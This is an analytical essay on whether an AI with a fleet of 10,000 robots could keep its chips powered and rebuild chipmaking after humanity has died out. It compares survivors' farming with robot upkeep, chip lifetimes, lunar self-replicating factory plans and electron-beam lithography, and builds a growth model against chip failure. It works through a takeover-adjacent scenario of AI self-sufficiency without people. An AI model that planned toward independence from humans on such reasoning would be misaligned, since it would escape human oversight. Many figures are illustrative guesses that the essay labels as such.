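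However, survivors would not have to farm at once. A person can get 2,100 kilocalories from about 620 grams of grain, so 10,000 people would eat about six tonnes a day. A store of 10,000 tonnes would feed them for more than four years if it stayed dry and free of rats. They could also use tractors. Rodriguez expected survivors to keep vehicles running for decades at least, with parts from abandoned ones. The fuel would be alcohol or gas from heated wood, although growing enough for even one car would take an immense amount of land. Their upkeep burden might therefore start low and rise towards 17% as grain and tractors ran out, or well above 17% if harvests were poor.

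### A person's food and a chip's electricity

The labour that an AI needs for its upkeep depends first on how much power it uses.

An adult who eats 2,100 kilocalories a day takes in energy at an average rate of roughly 100 watts. Nvidia rates its B200, an accelerator (a chip for AI calculations) common in data centres in 2026, at up to 1,000 watts. Nvidia's server with eight B200s also contains ordinary processors, network equipment and fans, and draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, or about 1.8 kilowatts per accelerator. Cooling equipment outside the server brings the total per accelerator to around 2 kilowatts. At full power, one accelerator with its supporting equipment therefore uses about as much energy as 20 people get from food.

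Running one accelerator continuously takes 48 kilowatt-hours a day. In a sunny region, with the equivalent of about five hours of full sun a day, a 400-watt solar panel produces 2 kilowatt-hours, of which perhaps 1.6 remain after wiring and battery losses. The accelerator would therefore need 30 panels. It would use 32 kilowatt-hours during the 16 hours of darkness and weak light. A 40 kilowatt-hour battery could supply this without draining completely, and many electric cars have a larger one. Getting through three overcast days would take about three car batteries of 60 kilowatt-hours each. In a northern winter with one hour of full sun a day, the accelerator would need 150 panels, so a desert would be a good location for an AI that could choose its site.

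The AI could also manage with fewer batteries by switching off at dusk. A chip that spends a winter without power will usually start again if a timer or other simple controller turns it on, whereas a person usually dies after two months without food. But daily heating and cooling strains the solder joints that hold a chip to its board, and robots that depend on the chips couldn't work at night.

Comparing watts overstates the chip's disadvantage, because plants turn very little sunlight into food. If a hectare yields one tonne of grain, which is poor by modern standards, feeding one person takes about 2,300 square metres. Thirty solar panels cover about 60 square metres. They also need little maintenance beyond washing, whereas the field must be ploughed, sown and harvested every year.

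People also use far more energy than they get from food. Rodriguez estimates that an average American's way of life uses about 90,000 kilowatt-hours a year, enough to run five accelerators. Survivors could give up most of that and stay alive. They could also get a little of it back quite easily, since researchers got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year by fitting a generator to a traditional windmill. The same windmill would run nearly three accelerators if the wind were steady or the AI had enough batteries.

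### How many chips each robot needs

The AI's upkeep depends heavily on how many accelerators it needs for each robot, and estimates differ enormously. In one online discussion, a commenter guessed that the chips in a self-driving car would be roughly enough to run a robot. Another participant rejected the view that every robot would need 10,000 high-quality graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip most AI accelerators are based on.

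The robots would need computing for both movement and planning. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has roughly 10 gigabytes of parameters, which would fill only a small part of one B200's memory, so a robot policy of that size probably needs no more than one accelerator per robot. A planner would be larger, but one with a trillion parameters at one byte each would take up about a terabyte, which fits in the memory of one eight-accelerator server. That server could plan for many robots in turn, so each robot would not need its own planner. But nobody knows how large a model would have to be to plan the recovery of industry, or how long it would have to run to plan each repair.

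The table shows what different ratios would mean for 10,000 robots. It assumes that each accelerator, with its share of the power and cooling equipment, needs ten hours of robot work a year. If the robots work 16 hours a day, the fleet supplies 58.4 million hours a year.

| Accelerators per robot | Total accelerators | Continuous power | Solar panels | Share of robot labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
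| 0.1 | 1,000 | 2 megawatts | 30,000 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 20 megawatts | 300,000 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 200 megawatts | 3 million | 1.7% |
| 100 | 1 million | 2 gigawatts | 30 million | 17% |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 200 gigawatts | 3 billion | 1,700% |

With one accelerator per robot, one large solar farm with batteries could power all the chips. Each robot would need about five more panels for charging, if it draws 500 watts while working. Most of the upkeep would be robot repairs. At ten hours each, repairs would take about 9% of the fleet's labour if each robot breaks down once a week, or 1% if it breaks down every 1,000 working hours. In both cases, the AI's total upkeep would be well below the 17% that people devote to farming in Rodriguez's improved case.

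At 100 accelerators per robot, this advantage disappears. Chips and power alone would take as much labour as the survivors' farming, and the AI would need about as much electricity as two nuclear reactors produce. At 10,000 per robot, the AI would need probably more accelerators than companies have ever made, and 17 times as much labour as all its robots could supply.

The ten hours is a guess. Data centre staff may well spend less time than that on each accelerator, but they can call a contractor and order new parts. Robots that had to diagnose every fault themselves and find a replacement in an abandoned building could easily spend ten times as long. At 100 hours per accelerator, keeping the AI's chips working would take as much labour as farming with only about ten accelerators for each robot. All these figures also assume that spare parts can be salvaged. Once the leftover stock is gone,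 the labour will include making them.

### Whether the power would stay on

The 2024 exchange that supplied the figure of 10,000 robots began as an argument about electricity. One participant said that if people were gone, the grid and other infrastructure would soon fail and the AI would shut off. The participant thought an AI would need at least a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots as capable as people.

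Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, questioned how soon the power would fail. He argued that solar panels and radioisotope generators, which run on the heat of decaying radioactive material, would last indefinitely without attention, and that nuclear and hydroelectric plants could run by themselves for weeks or months. An AI that controlled enough networked equipment could also shut the grid down in an orderly way instead of letting it crash. Most importantly, the AI would not need the whole grid, because it could start from any single site that still worked. For example, a blackout in the rest of the country would not affect a data centre with its own nuclear plant.

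Some of these examples are too optimistic. A grid has to match supply to demand constantly, and protective switches disconnect power plants when the two differ too much. A nuclear reactor that loses its connection to the grid normally shuts itself down, and its cooling pumps then need power from somewhere else. Radioisotope generators run for decades, but the one on NASA's Curiosity rover produced only about 110 watts when new. Solar panels lose a little output every year, and the inverters that convert their current often fail after 10 to 15 years.

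These corrections don't undermine the argument about a single site. The other participant accepted that some power might last for months, and explained that the original objection was to a story in which the AI could not maintain its infrastructure. In the reference case, where the machines start out idle, much of the grid is down anyway. The AI needs only one site that has enough power for its chips and that it can keep running. At one accelerator per robot, a solar farm would supply enough.

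Steven Byrnes later imagined a much smaller starting point. His post *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) discussed scenarios in which a superintelligence needs very little computing power, like a "brain in a box in a basement". In the comments, he supposed that everyone had died and left an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann on one chip, with a solar panel and two teleoperated robots. The AI could run another copy of itself for each chip and panel the robots salvaged, and control each new robot they built from scrap. If one robot broke, the other could repair it.

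A critic replied that the generators would break down within weeks or months and that the AI would have no power after two weeks at most, citing two Reddit threads, one from a forum about surviving zombies. Byrnes answered that he had included the solar panel so that the AI would not need a grid. He admitted that home solar panels where he lives are wired to switch off when the grid does, but he thought a resourceful electrical engineer could get round this with common parts. The critic, who had missed the solar panel, conceded that an AI with one could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly. Earlier, the critic had guessed, without any calculation, that rebuilding would take at least 300 to 3,000 years, because an AI would have fewer accessible resources and much less computing power than modern civilisation.

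One 400-watt solar panel supplies about 1.6 kilowatt-hours a day, or 67 watts on average. That could run a laptop around the clock, but it would run a B200 and its share of a server for only 48 minutes a day. The story therefore works with a single panel only if a mind like von Neumann's can run on a laptop. If it needs a B200, the AI must start with 30 panels and a car battery. That is still modest, but a mind that needs a thousand B200s would have to start with a small power station.

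### How long chips last

Even with unlimited electricity, the AI would run only as long as its chips did. AI Impacts estimates that GPUs last about five to seven years. Gwern estimated that half of all chips would still work after several decades, particularly if nobody was using them. He expected billions of GPUs and ordinary processors to work even a century later, perhaps after mild repair, and thought that new ones still in warehouses or in transit would number in the millions.

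The figures differ so much partly because a chip's lifetime can mean how long it works or how long its owner keeps it. Companies often replace accelerators after five or six years, even though many still work, because newer ones do more calculations for the same electricity. An AI that could not buy new chips would keep using the old ones that still worked.

Failure rates from large computers give some idea of how long that would be. In 2024 Meta reported on 54 days of training its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Faulty GPUs interrupted the run 148 times, and faults in their high-speed memory interrupted it another 72 times. Those 220 faults are equivalent to about 9% of the GPUs a year. If every fault had destroyed a chip, the average life would be 11 years. Engineers can often clear such faults by restarting the machine, so the chips might last longer. But these chips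 were fairly new, and a 54-day count cannot show wear that sets in after years.

The Titan supercomputer in Tennessee has a longer record, with 18,688 GPUs and about six years of productive use. During that time, its operators had to rework the GPUs' mechanical parts and circuit boards. Researchers analysed more than 100,000 combined years of GPU operation and found that reliability depended strongly on how well the machine carried heat away. Thousands of GPUs can therefore work for six years, but they may do so only because people keep repairing them.

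Heat matters because it speeds up several kinds of ageing, such as the slow drift of metal atoms in a chip's wiring. Engineers estimate the effect with the Arrhenius equation. Cooling a chip from temperature *T*₂ to *T*₁, both in kelvins, slows ageing by a factor of

exp[(*E*/*k*)(1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)],

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *E* is an energy that depends on the type of ageing. With a typical *E* of 0.7 electronvolts, cooling a chip from 85°C to 55°C slows ageing about eightfold. Byrnes had the same idea when he said that an AI would take extremely good care of chips it could not replace, keeping them free of dust and well below their rated temperature. This supports a life of decades for a carefully treated chip, but only if heat is what would have killed it. A cracked solder joint or a leak of cooling water can destroy a chip at any temperature.

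Cheaper parts may fail before the chip does. Manufacturers often rate server fans for 50,000 to 70,000 hours, or six to eight years of continuous use. Many power supplies contain capacitors filled with a liquid that slowly dries out. By the usual rule, a capacitor's life doubles for every 10°C of cooling, so one rated for 5,000 hours at 105°C would last about 80,000 hours, or nine years, at 65°C. Even robots with fairly clumsy hands could replace fans and power supplies with salvaged ones. An accelerator's high-speed memory is much harder to replace because manufacturers bond it into the same package as the processor. About a third of Meta's 220 faults were in that memory.

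Storage avoids most of this wear. An unused chip carries no current and stays cool, though damp air can corrode its contacts. Flash memory can also lose data in storage, because it holds the data as electric charge that gradually leaks away. A heavily used solid-state drive may lose its contents after a year or so without power. The small flash chips that hold a circuit board's start-up program last much longer and are often rated for about 20 years, but after several decades an otherwise working accelerator might not start. The AI could restore these programs if it had saved copies and the right equipment. It would also have to power up the drives that hold its own weights from time to time, or copy the weights to something more durable.

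Buildings may fail before the chips stored in them. Rodriguez expected modern houses to last only a few decades, and a warehouse with a leaking roof would not protect electronics for long. Gwern's figure of a century seems more plausible for chips the AI moves somewhere dry than for chips it leaves in place.

If chips fail at a constant rate, the share still working after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is their average life. The table compares an average life of six years, in the middle of the AI Impacts range, with the 11-year average calculated from Meta's faults and with a 30-year half-life. The 30-year figure is one way to quantify Gwern's "decades".

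| Assumed life | Working after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-year average | 19% | 3.6% | 0.02% |
| 11-year average | 40% | 16% | 1.1% |
| 30-year half-life | 79% | 63% | 31% |

Real chips probably do not fail at a constant rate. If most wore out at around the same age, an average lifespan of six years would leave almost none working after 20 years, while a 30-year half-life would leave more than 63% working.

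But an AI would not have to run all its chips at once. Suppose it could collect 10 million working accelerators and ran 10,000 of them, one per robot, replacing each as it failed. If chips in use last six years on average and stored chips fail just as fast, the AI could keep 10,000 running for about 41 years. If stored chips have a 30-year half-life, it could keep them running for about 214 years. Collecting the chips would take the whole fleet about two months at an hour per chip, not counting travel between continents, which could take far longer.

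This favours Gwern's conclusion even on the AI Impacts figure, provided the AI needs few chips. At 100 accelerators per robot, it would need a million running. The same 10 million would then last only 14 years if stored chips age as fast as those in use, or 35 years if they have the 30-year half-life. After that, the AI would have fewer working chips every year unless it had learned to make new ones.

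## Making new workers, parts and chips

People can have children without any industry. In pre-industrial societies nearly half of all children died before adulthood, and childbirth killed many mothers, yet populations still grew, so the survivors' numbers can increase even if their workshops fail. A new robot needs motors, bearings, cameras and chips, and the factories that make these are among the things the AI is trying to restart. Without working factories, the AI's robots and chips will eventually wear out, however many spares it has.

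### When the outside parts run out

Suppose a workshop makes 57 kilograms of a 60-kilogram robot, or 95% by mass, and takes the other 3 kilograms, including every chip, from a warehouse. If the warehouse holds chips for 90,000 robots, a fleet of 10,000 can grow to at most 100,000, and then it shrinks as robots wear out. The workshop could raise its share to 99% by learning to make bearings and magnets, but growth would stop at the same point because it still couldn't make chips.

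A bigger warehouse of chips adds only a few doublings, because each doubling uses as many chips as the whole fleet already contains. A fleet of *R* robots with stored chips for *S* more can double log₂(1 + *S*/*R*) times. The fleet in this example can double 3.3 times, and with ten times as many stored chips it could double 6.5 times.

Full closure is hard because the machine that makes a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires on average *r* further kinds that the factory lacks. Each of those requires *r* more on average, and so on, so the total is 1,000/(1 − *r*). If *r* is 0.5, the factory must make 2,000 kinds of part. If *r* is 0.99, it must make 100,000, and if *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends. Industry as a whole makes all its own machines, so the list must end somewhere, but perhaps only once the factory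 is the size of a modern economy.

### Plans for factories on the Moon

Most engineering work on closure concerns the Moon, where every kilogram from Earth is expensive. The best-known study, NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982), describes a design for a factory that could copy itself from lunar soil. A 100-tonne "seed" would land, spend a year setting itself up, and then make 100 tonnes of similar machinery a year. It would need closure in matter, energy and information, meaning that it could make all its own parts, power itself and control its own work. It would also have to make enough of each part, fast enough.

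The team assumed the mass and the replication time. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains that it chose 100 tonnes partly because NASA could plausibly land that much and partly because earlier studies had used similar figures, and that it chose one year for similar reasons. The team also allowed only 7 tonnes and 20 kilowatts for making chips. In 1980 a leading processor had tens of thousands of transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's calculations. A single machine for printing the finest patterns on today's chips weighs about 180 tonnes.

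The study is more informative about how much extra soil the factory would have to process to supply the last few per cent of its material. The team calculated that 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of new machinery would supply more than 90% of the material, but the rest included rare elements. For full closure, a factory that used the same 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. The team's own design used only 18 elements and would need 45 kilograms.

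Because of this steep rise, NASA's team thought it might be cheaper to make 90% to 95% of the factory on the Moon and import the rest as "vitamin parts", such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) describes a spacecraft that would likewise bring the optical and laser parts for its 3D printers from Earth, because a machine that could make them would be too hard to copy.

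*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting with a much smaller seed than NASA's and improving it. The first machines would be too simple to copy themselves, so they would use poor alloys to build a cruder second generation, 2.5 times as heavy for the same work. Later generations would gradually catch up with industry on Earth.

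| Generation | Electronics from Earth | Target share of electronics made on the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete machines | None |
| 2 | Complete electronics boxes | None or only crude components |
| 3 | Chips | 90% |
| 4 | Chips, including those for the first chip-printing machines | 95% |
| 5 | A few remaining items | 99% |
| 6 | Nothing | 100% |

In their model, landing 12 tonnes over about 20 years is enough to reach the sixth generation, which has 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. Landing 41 tonnes allows faster growth, to as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. Without local chipmaking, the mass sent from Earth grows exponentially, because the expanding industry needs more and more chips that it can't make itself.

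The percentages in the table are targets that Metzger and colleagues put into the model. They assumed that after a couple of decades of progress, robots would build chip-printing machines on the Moon as easily as people do on Earth, without working out how a chip factory would run there. The model shows how fast an industry could grow if it solved chipmaking on schedule, so it isn't evidence of whether an AI could solve chipmaking.

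### Electronics without a chip factory

In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), the engineer Alex Ellery considered chipmaking totally infeasible for a self-replicating machine, because a modern chip factory uses around 30 complex physical and chemical processes and a large stock of chemicals. He argued that designers must reduce the variety of materials, parts and processes for such a machine to achieve closure, the ability to make everything it needs to copy itself.

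Ellery proposed building almost everything around two components, the electric motor and the vacuum tube. Motors drive lathes, pumps, drills and robot arms. A vacuum tube controls a current by passing electrons through a vacuum inside a glass or ceramic shell, and a factory can make one from nickel, tungsten and glass. Instead of general-purpose computers, the robots would have circuits of simple artificial neurons, each of which switches its output according to the sum of its inputs. His team tested two of these neurons on a small desktop robot, which steered around obstacles. The team had not yet printed a complete motor or a working circuit.

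An AI would need far more than two neurons. The robot policy π0.7 has 5 billion parameters. If each parameter needed only one tube, and each tube drew one watt, which is low for a tube's heater, the policy would use 5 gigawatts. Ellery mentions a BBC transmitter tube that lasted 232,592 hours, or more than 26 years. If all 5 billion tubes lasted that long on average, about six would still fail every second.

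An AI could still use vacuum tubes or other crude components to control pumps, furnaces and lathes. This would leave the good chips for the robots and the AI itself, which crude components couldn't run.

### What changes on Earth

In all these plans, people on Earth are available to help. In the plan by Metzger and colleagues, those people supply knowledge, operate the early robots remotely and send chips for several generations. The AI in the reference case has the knowledge and can operate robots, but it needs chips to do so. Leftover stock can supply "vitamins" for a time, but it shrinks with use and contains only parts that people had already made. Earth also has rain and rust, and it lacks the natural vacuum of space, which would help in making vacuum tubes.

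Much else is easier on Earth than on the Moon. Nobody has to launch anything, so the AI could start with thousands of tonnes of existing machine tools. It could melt down cars instead of processing soil for rare elements. Ellery had to ration plastic because the Moon has little carbon, and to import chlorine and sodium, whereas Earth has plenty of all three. Printing speed also matters less, because a foundry on Earth can pour tonnes of metal in an hour. In the lunar model, printers make half a kilogram of parts an hour, although commercial ones managed only 0.10 to 0.15. At the slower speed, each generation could take ten years to build the next.

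Metal parts should therefore be fairly easy to make for an AI whose robots can use their hands well enough. The AI would reach high closure by mass early, but this would be little indication of whether it could survive.

### Whether each copy would be worse

In Byrnes's story, a robot builds another from salvaged car parts. A critic suspected that each copy would lose some reliability and finesse while the work wore down the original, so the fleet would never get started. If each robot worked 10% less well than its builder, the tenth generation would work 39% as well as the first.

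NASA's team discussed an old version of this worry, the claim that a machine can only make machines simpler than itself, and found no logical basis for it. In the 1940s John von Neumann had already described a machine that builds another by following stored instructions, and then copies the instructions too. Each new machine is built from the original design, so it need not have the dents and loose joints of the machine that built it.

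Precision need not decline either. In the nineteenth century, machinists made very flat plates from rough ones by rubbing three together in pairs and scraping off the high spots, since all three can match one another only if they are flat. A rebuilder would also inherit accurate lathes, and measuring blocks for checking every new part.

The critic is probably right about a robot assembled by hand from scrap, because a windscreen-wiper motor would work poorly as an elbow joint however good the plans are. Wear also matters, because a robot that breaks down before it finishes one good replacement shrinks the fleet, even if it copies parts perfectly. But an AI with 10,000 robots could use some of them to restart a machine shop before it tried to build new ones. The second generation could then be cruder than the first, as in the plan for the Moon, without making the third cruder still.

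### What making a chip involves

Chipmaking starts with quartz, a common mineral. A furnace heats it with carbon to produce silicon that is about 99% pure. The silicon then reacts with hydrogen chloride to form a liquid. A plant distils the liquid repeatedly and turns it back into solid silicon with at most about one foreign atom in a billion. Another furnace melts the purified silicon and slowly draws out a single large crystal, which saws cut into thin discs called wafers.

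A chip factory builds the circuits on each wafer in layers. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist and projects a pattern onto it through a mask, which is called lithography. Other machines then etch away material, deposit new films or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. An advanced chip takes around 1,000 steps. If each step left 99.9% of the chips undamaged, 37% would survive. At 99% per step, fewer than one in 20,000 would.

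Dust can ruin a circuit, so the cleanest areas of a chip factory allow only a few dozen particles of half a micrometre or larger per cubic metre, compared with millions in ordinary air. Robots have an advantage over people because they don't shed skin, although their worn gears shed metal and grease. In modern factories, machines already carry most wafers in sealed boxes.

The number of suppliers is a bigger problem. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, says each one contains about 100,000 parts. It buys from roughly 5,000 suppliers, though not all of them make parts. If the AI divided its robots evenly among those suppliers, each would get two.

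An AI would not have to build a lithography machine at first, because the leftover stock includes working ones. Many factories still make simple chips on equipment from the 1990s, which suggests that chip-making machines can last for decades if somebody repairs them. The AI might therefore have decades to learn to make new ones. It would need fresh chemicals much sooner, because photoresist usually keeps for only six months to a year, even when chilled.

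### How good the chips must be

One determined person can make the simplest chips. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, a student, made chips with 100 transistors each in his parents' garage in New Jersey. He used salvaged equipment and surplus wafers on which a factory had already deposited some of the layers, so he too relied on leftover stock. In 2019 researchers at MIT reported a processor with about 14,000 carbon-nanotube transistors. Japanese engineers have developed a "minimal fab", a line of narrow machines that process wafers half an inch across. It needs no clean room because the wafer travels in a sealed capsule. It makes patterns roughly a micrometre wide, about as fine as those on chips from the late 1980s.

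Nvidia's B200 has 208 billion transistors, but an AI might manage with much older chips. The table estimates how many chips of different ages would run a robot policy the size of π0.7. It assumes that the policy processes about 1,000 pieces of image and text every second, with two calculations per parameter for each piece, which requires 10 trillion calculations a second. It also assumes that each chip achieves a third of its maximum speed.

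| Chip | Manufacturing process | Transistors | Chips per robot | Power per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 (1971) | 10 micrometres | 2,300 | About 300 million | Hundreds of megawatts |
| Nvidia GeForce 8800 GTX (2006) | 90 nanometres | 681 million | About 90 | 13 kilowatts |
| Nvidia K20X (2012) | 28 nanometres | 7.1 billion | About 8 | 2 kilowatts |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 4-nanometre class | 208 billion | About 1/75 | 13 watts |

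Zeloof's transistors were about the size of those in the Intel 4004, so home-made chips could control a pump but could not run the AI that controls a robot. The K20X, the GPU in the Titan supercomputer, is much more promising, and factories made it without the most advanced type of lithography machine. An AI that needs modest computing power could therefore aim to make chips like those of 2012 instead of those of 2024.

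The estimate covers only the robot policy. Storing a planner with a trillion parameters at one byte each would take about 170 K20Xs, and the planner would run slowly on them. The AI would also have to make memory chips, which need a different process. Although 28-nanometre chips are easier to make than 4-nanometre ones, they still require very pure silicon, clean rooms and hundreds of steps.

### Printing chips with electron beams

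Byrnes argued that today's supply chains are complicated because people want cheap goods in large numbers, and nobody has tried to make them simple. He suggested that an AI could avoid the machines that are hardest to build by using electron-beam lithography to make chips. This method draws a pattern directly on the wafer with a narrow beam of electrons. It is much slower than projecting the whole pattern at once, but Byrnes thought the underlying technology was much simpler.

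The time it takes to draw a layer is

*t* = *DA*/*I*,

where *D* is the electric charge the photoresist needs per unit of area, *A* is the area the beam must cover, and *I* is the beam's current. A typical *D* is 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, and a beam narrow enough for very fine patterns might carry one nanoampere. The B200's two pieces of silicon have a combined area of about 16 square centimetres. If the pattern covers half of that, drawing one layer takes 800,000 seconds, or more than nine days. Twenty such layers would take six months. ASML says its fastest advanced machines can expose 220 wafers an hour, and each wafer has room for about 30 B200s, so one layer of one B200 takes about half a second.

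Electron beams are thus more than a million times slower, but the AI might not need many chips. If it runs eight K20Xs for each of its 10,000 robots and each chip lasts six years, it would have to replace about 13,000 a year. These would fit on around 150 wafers if every chip worked, and a large factory finishes about that many wafers in an hour. For these coarser patterns, a stronger beam of 10 nanoamperes could draw the 40 or so layers of one chip in about two weeks. Keeping up would take roughly 500 machines, without counting memory or rejected chips, which is a lot to find and maintain but not an absurd number.

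More beams would speed up the work. The Dutch company Mapper designed a machine with 65,000 of them, which was meant to expose about one wafer an hour with patterns suitable for 28-nanometre chips. One such machine could expose the AI's 150 wafers in about eight months. But Mapper went bankrupt in 2018, before its machines reached mass production. Its design was also more complex than the simple, slow version of the technology, since the device that switched the beams on and off was itself a chip.

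Even so, Byrnes is right that a rebuilder who needs few chips can use methods that no company would choose. But his suggestion helps with only one part of the process. After the beam has drawn a layer, the AI still has to etch it, add new films and start again with fresh photoresist, and it still needs pure wafers. If the AI restarts an old factory, lithography may be its smallest problem, because the factory already has machines for it.

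### How many workers industry needs

In 2010 the science fiction writer Charles Stross estimated that maintaining present technology takes between 100 million and a billion people. The upper figure, as quoted in the economist Tyler Cowen's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?*, covers roughly the populations of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones. The lower figure is more of a guess. Stross supported it with examples such as civil aviation, which alone might need half a million specialists. Cowen guessed that if the world had only one billion people, mostly from the wealthier countries, they would be about 15% poorer.

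In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2025), estimated that about 600 million people would be needed. He took the population of the United States as 400 million, which is somewhat too high, then added 100 million people abroad who produce its imports and another 100 million who supply those producers. A commenter thought that 500,000 to a million might be enough with better automation and small-scale production. Cotra and Lee's uncertain guess of tens of millions falls between the two. In their debate, Lee also said that the number might be anywhere from millions to hundreds of millions.

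Part of Stross's figure comes from training. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, which quotes his essay at length, gives the example of a speciality with only 500 workers. It must train 20 people a year to replace those who leave, and allow for dropouts. If training takes eight years and each teacher has ten students, the speciality needs 160 students and 16 teachers as well as its 500 workers. Students and teachers then make up about a quarter of everyone involved.

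Copying skills removes that quarter, and it also removes the need for a minimum number of people in each speciality. A human speciality needs that minimum to survive retirements and accidents, even if there is little work. If industry had 10,000 specialities and each needed at least 50 people, it would need 500,000 people however little it produced. An AI could store all 10,000 skills, and the same robot could repair a crane on Monday and a furnace on Tuesday. This works only for skills the AI already has.

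Stross's figure also includes many people an AI wouldn't need. About half of a human population is too young, too old or otherwise not in work, and many workers feed, house, teach or nurse other people. If a quarter of the 100 million did work that an AI would still need, and training took up a quarter of those, about 19 million would be left. These shares are only illustrative, but copying skills would not bring the number anywhere near 10,000.

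The remaining work is mostly physical and spread across many places, and copying a file does not put a robot in a second place. Lee's example of the mine in Chile shows this, as do the chemical plants that supply a chip factory, since each plant needs somebody to unblock its pipes. Stross argued that nobody can simplify a society that depends on thousands of specialities and prompt deliveries without accepting huge inefficiencies. He pointed out that the crew of an early nineteenth-century sailing ship could maintain almost all of it with the tools they carried, which is impossible with an airliner.

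An AI could accept such inefficiencies, since it has no customers. Its fleet is also so small that it could get copper from office buildings instead of the mine in Chile. Chips are light, so one factory could supply every robot, as Metzger and colleagues also proposed for the Moon. Making 150 wafers a year would take little of the robots' time at most plants, so a team could run one plant for a few weeks, store what it made and move on to the next. This would be harder with photoresist and other chemicals that spoil, or with furnaces that crack when they cool.

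Nobody has counted how many plants such a minimal chip industry would need. Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain that sustains AI, record what people and robots do at each step, and track how the number of people changes. If making a very small supply of 2012-style chips required 200 plants, 10,000 robots would provide 50 for each plant. If it required 5,000 plants, there would be two robots for each, and the fleet would need to build more robots, if it could, before making its first chip. The larger fleet would also use up the leftover chips sooner.

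## Whether AI would rebuild faster or slower

A fleet of robots could in principle grow much faster than a human population, but only while it has chips, and leftover chips fail over time even in storage. A simple model shows how chip failure limits the fleet's growth. Its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured most of the quantities in it.

### Growth and its deadline

Suppose each robot builds *b* new robots a year, counting its share of the work on parts and materials, and robots fail beyond repair at a rate of *d* a year. The fleet then grows at the rate *b* − *d*, so a fleet that starts with *R*₀ robots has, after *t* years,

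*R*₀e^((*b* − *d*)*t*).

Most of the differences between robots and people affect either *b*, the number of new robots each robot builds per year, or *d*, the yearly rate at which robots fail. Clumsy hands, missing know-how and time spent on repairs all reduce *b*, while wear increases *d*. If *d* is 1, a robot lasts a year on average. The fleet then doubles every 0.69 years if *b* is 2, but halves every 1.4 years if *b* is 0.5, falling from 10,000 robots to 1,000 in less than five years.

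People multiply more slowly than robots could. At 3% a year, which is fast for a human population, their numbers double in about 23 years, and 10,000 survivors need about 307 years to become 100 million. Robots that doubled in number every year would need about 13 years for the same growth.

The robots would run short of chips first, though. Suppose each robot needs one accelerator chip, and the AI has collected 10 million that last six years on average. A fleet that doubled every year would use them up in about eight years, when it had 2.6 million robots. To keep growing, it would already have to be making chips.

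A more careful AI would stop growing once it had enough robots to run a chip industry, and save the remaining chips. Say the industry needs *K* robots, and then *s* years of practice before it produces anything usable. The first new chips arrive after

ln(*K*/*R*₀)/(*b* − *d*) + *s* years.

Meanwhile the old chips are failing. If the AI starts with *M* of them, they last *m* years on average, and each robot needs *c*, they can supply *K* robots for

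*m* ln(*M*/(*cK*)) years.

The AI succeeds if the first number is smaller than the second.

Suppose the chip industry needs 5,000 plants with 50 robots at each, or 250,000 robots in all, and ten years of practice. If *b* is 2 and *d* is 1, the fleet reaches 250,000 in 3.2 years and the first new chips arrive in year 13. They arrive in time, because the 10 million leftover chips can supply 250,000 robots until year 22. About 1.1 million of the old chips still work in year 13.

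Now suppose each robot builds only 1.2 others a year. The fleet would reach its full size of 250,000 after 16 years, and the ten years of practice would end in year 26. But the leftover chips would run short in year 22, four years before the chip industry made its first useful product, and the AI would have to start switching robots off. It could narrow the gap by practising with the robots it already had instead of waiting for the whole fleet.

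The table changes one assumption of the successful case at a time.

| Change | First new chips | Leftover chips run short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 13 | Year 22 | 9 years to spare |
| No robot building for the first two years | Year 17 | Year 22 | 5 years to spare |
| Half as many leftover chips | Year 13 | Year 18 | 5 years to spare |
| Chip industry needs twice as many robots | Year 14 | Year 18 | 4 years to spare |
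| Practice takes 20 years | Year 23 | Year 22 | 1 year late |
| Chips last 3 years on average | Year 13 | Year 11 | 2 years late |
| Each robot builds 1.2 a year | Year 26 | Year 22 | 4 years late |
| Each robot needs ten accelerators | Year 13 | Year 8 | 5 years late |
| Each robot builds 1 a year | Never | Year 22 | Fleet never grows |

How far the building rate exceeds the failure rate matters most. Halving *b* from 2 to 1 ends growth, while halving the leftover stock adds only four years to the rebuilding, because the stock enters the formula through a logarithm. Even if 10,000 robots were enough to run a chip industry, the AI would fail if *b* stayed below *d*. At *b* = 0.5, only about 67 of the 10,000 would be left after ten years of practice.

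Once *b* is comfortably above *d*, raising it further helps much less. If *b* doubles from 2 to 4, the AI makes its first chips only two years sooner. It would then gain more from making its existing chips last longer or from learning chipmaking faster.

The survivors have no such deadline. Growing at 3% a year, they would need 107 years to reach 250,000 people. Their leftover computers would fail long before then, but the survivors could live without them. In this model the AI either rebuilds within a few decades or stops, and fairly small changes in the assumptions can change which of these happens.

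### What the model leaves out

Omitting raw materials matters least at first, because 250,000 60-kilogram robots would together weigh only about as much as 10,000 cars.

Accidents would be more serious for a small industry, because it would have only one plant of each kind. If it had 200 plants and each had a 1% chance of a serious fire in any year, it would average two serious fires a year. Any one of them could stop chipmaking until the robots had repaired the damage.

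Coordination may be harder still. The model gives the whole industry one practice time, but the first chip needs every plant to work. If each of 200 plants independently had a 95% chance of being ready by year ten, the chance of all being ready would be about one in 29,000. The AI could improve the odds by moving robots from finished plants to late ones, but the practice time would still depend on the slowest plant.

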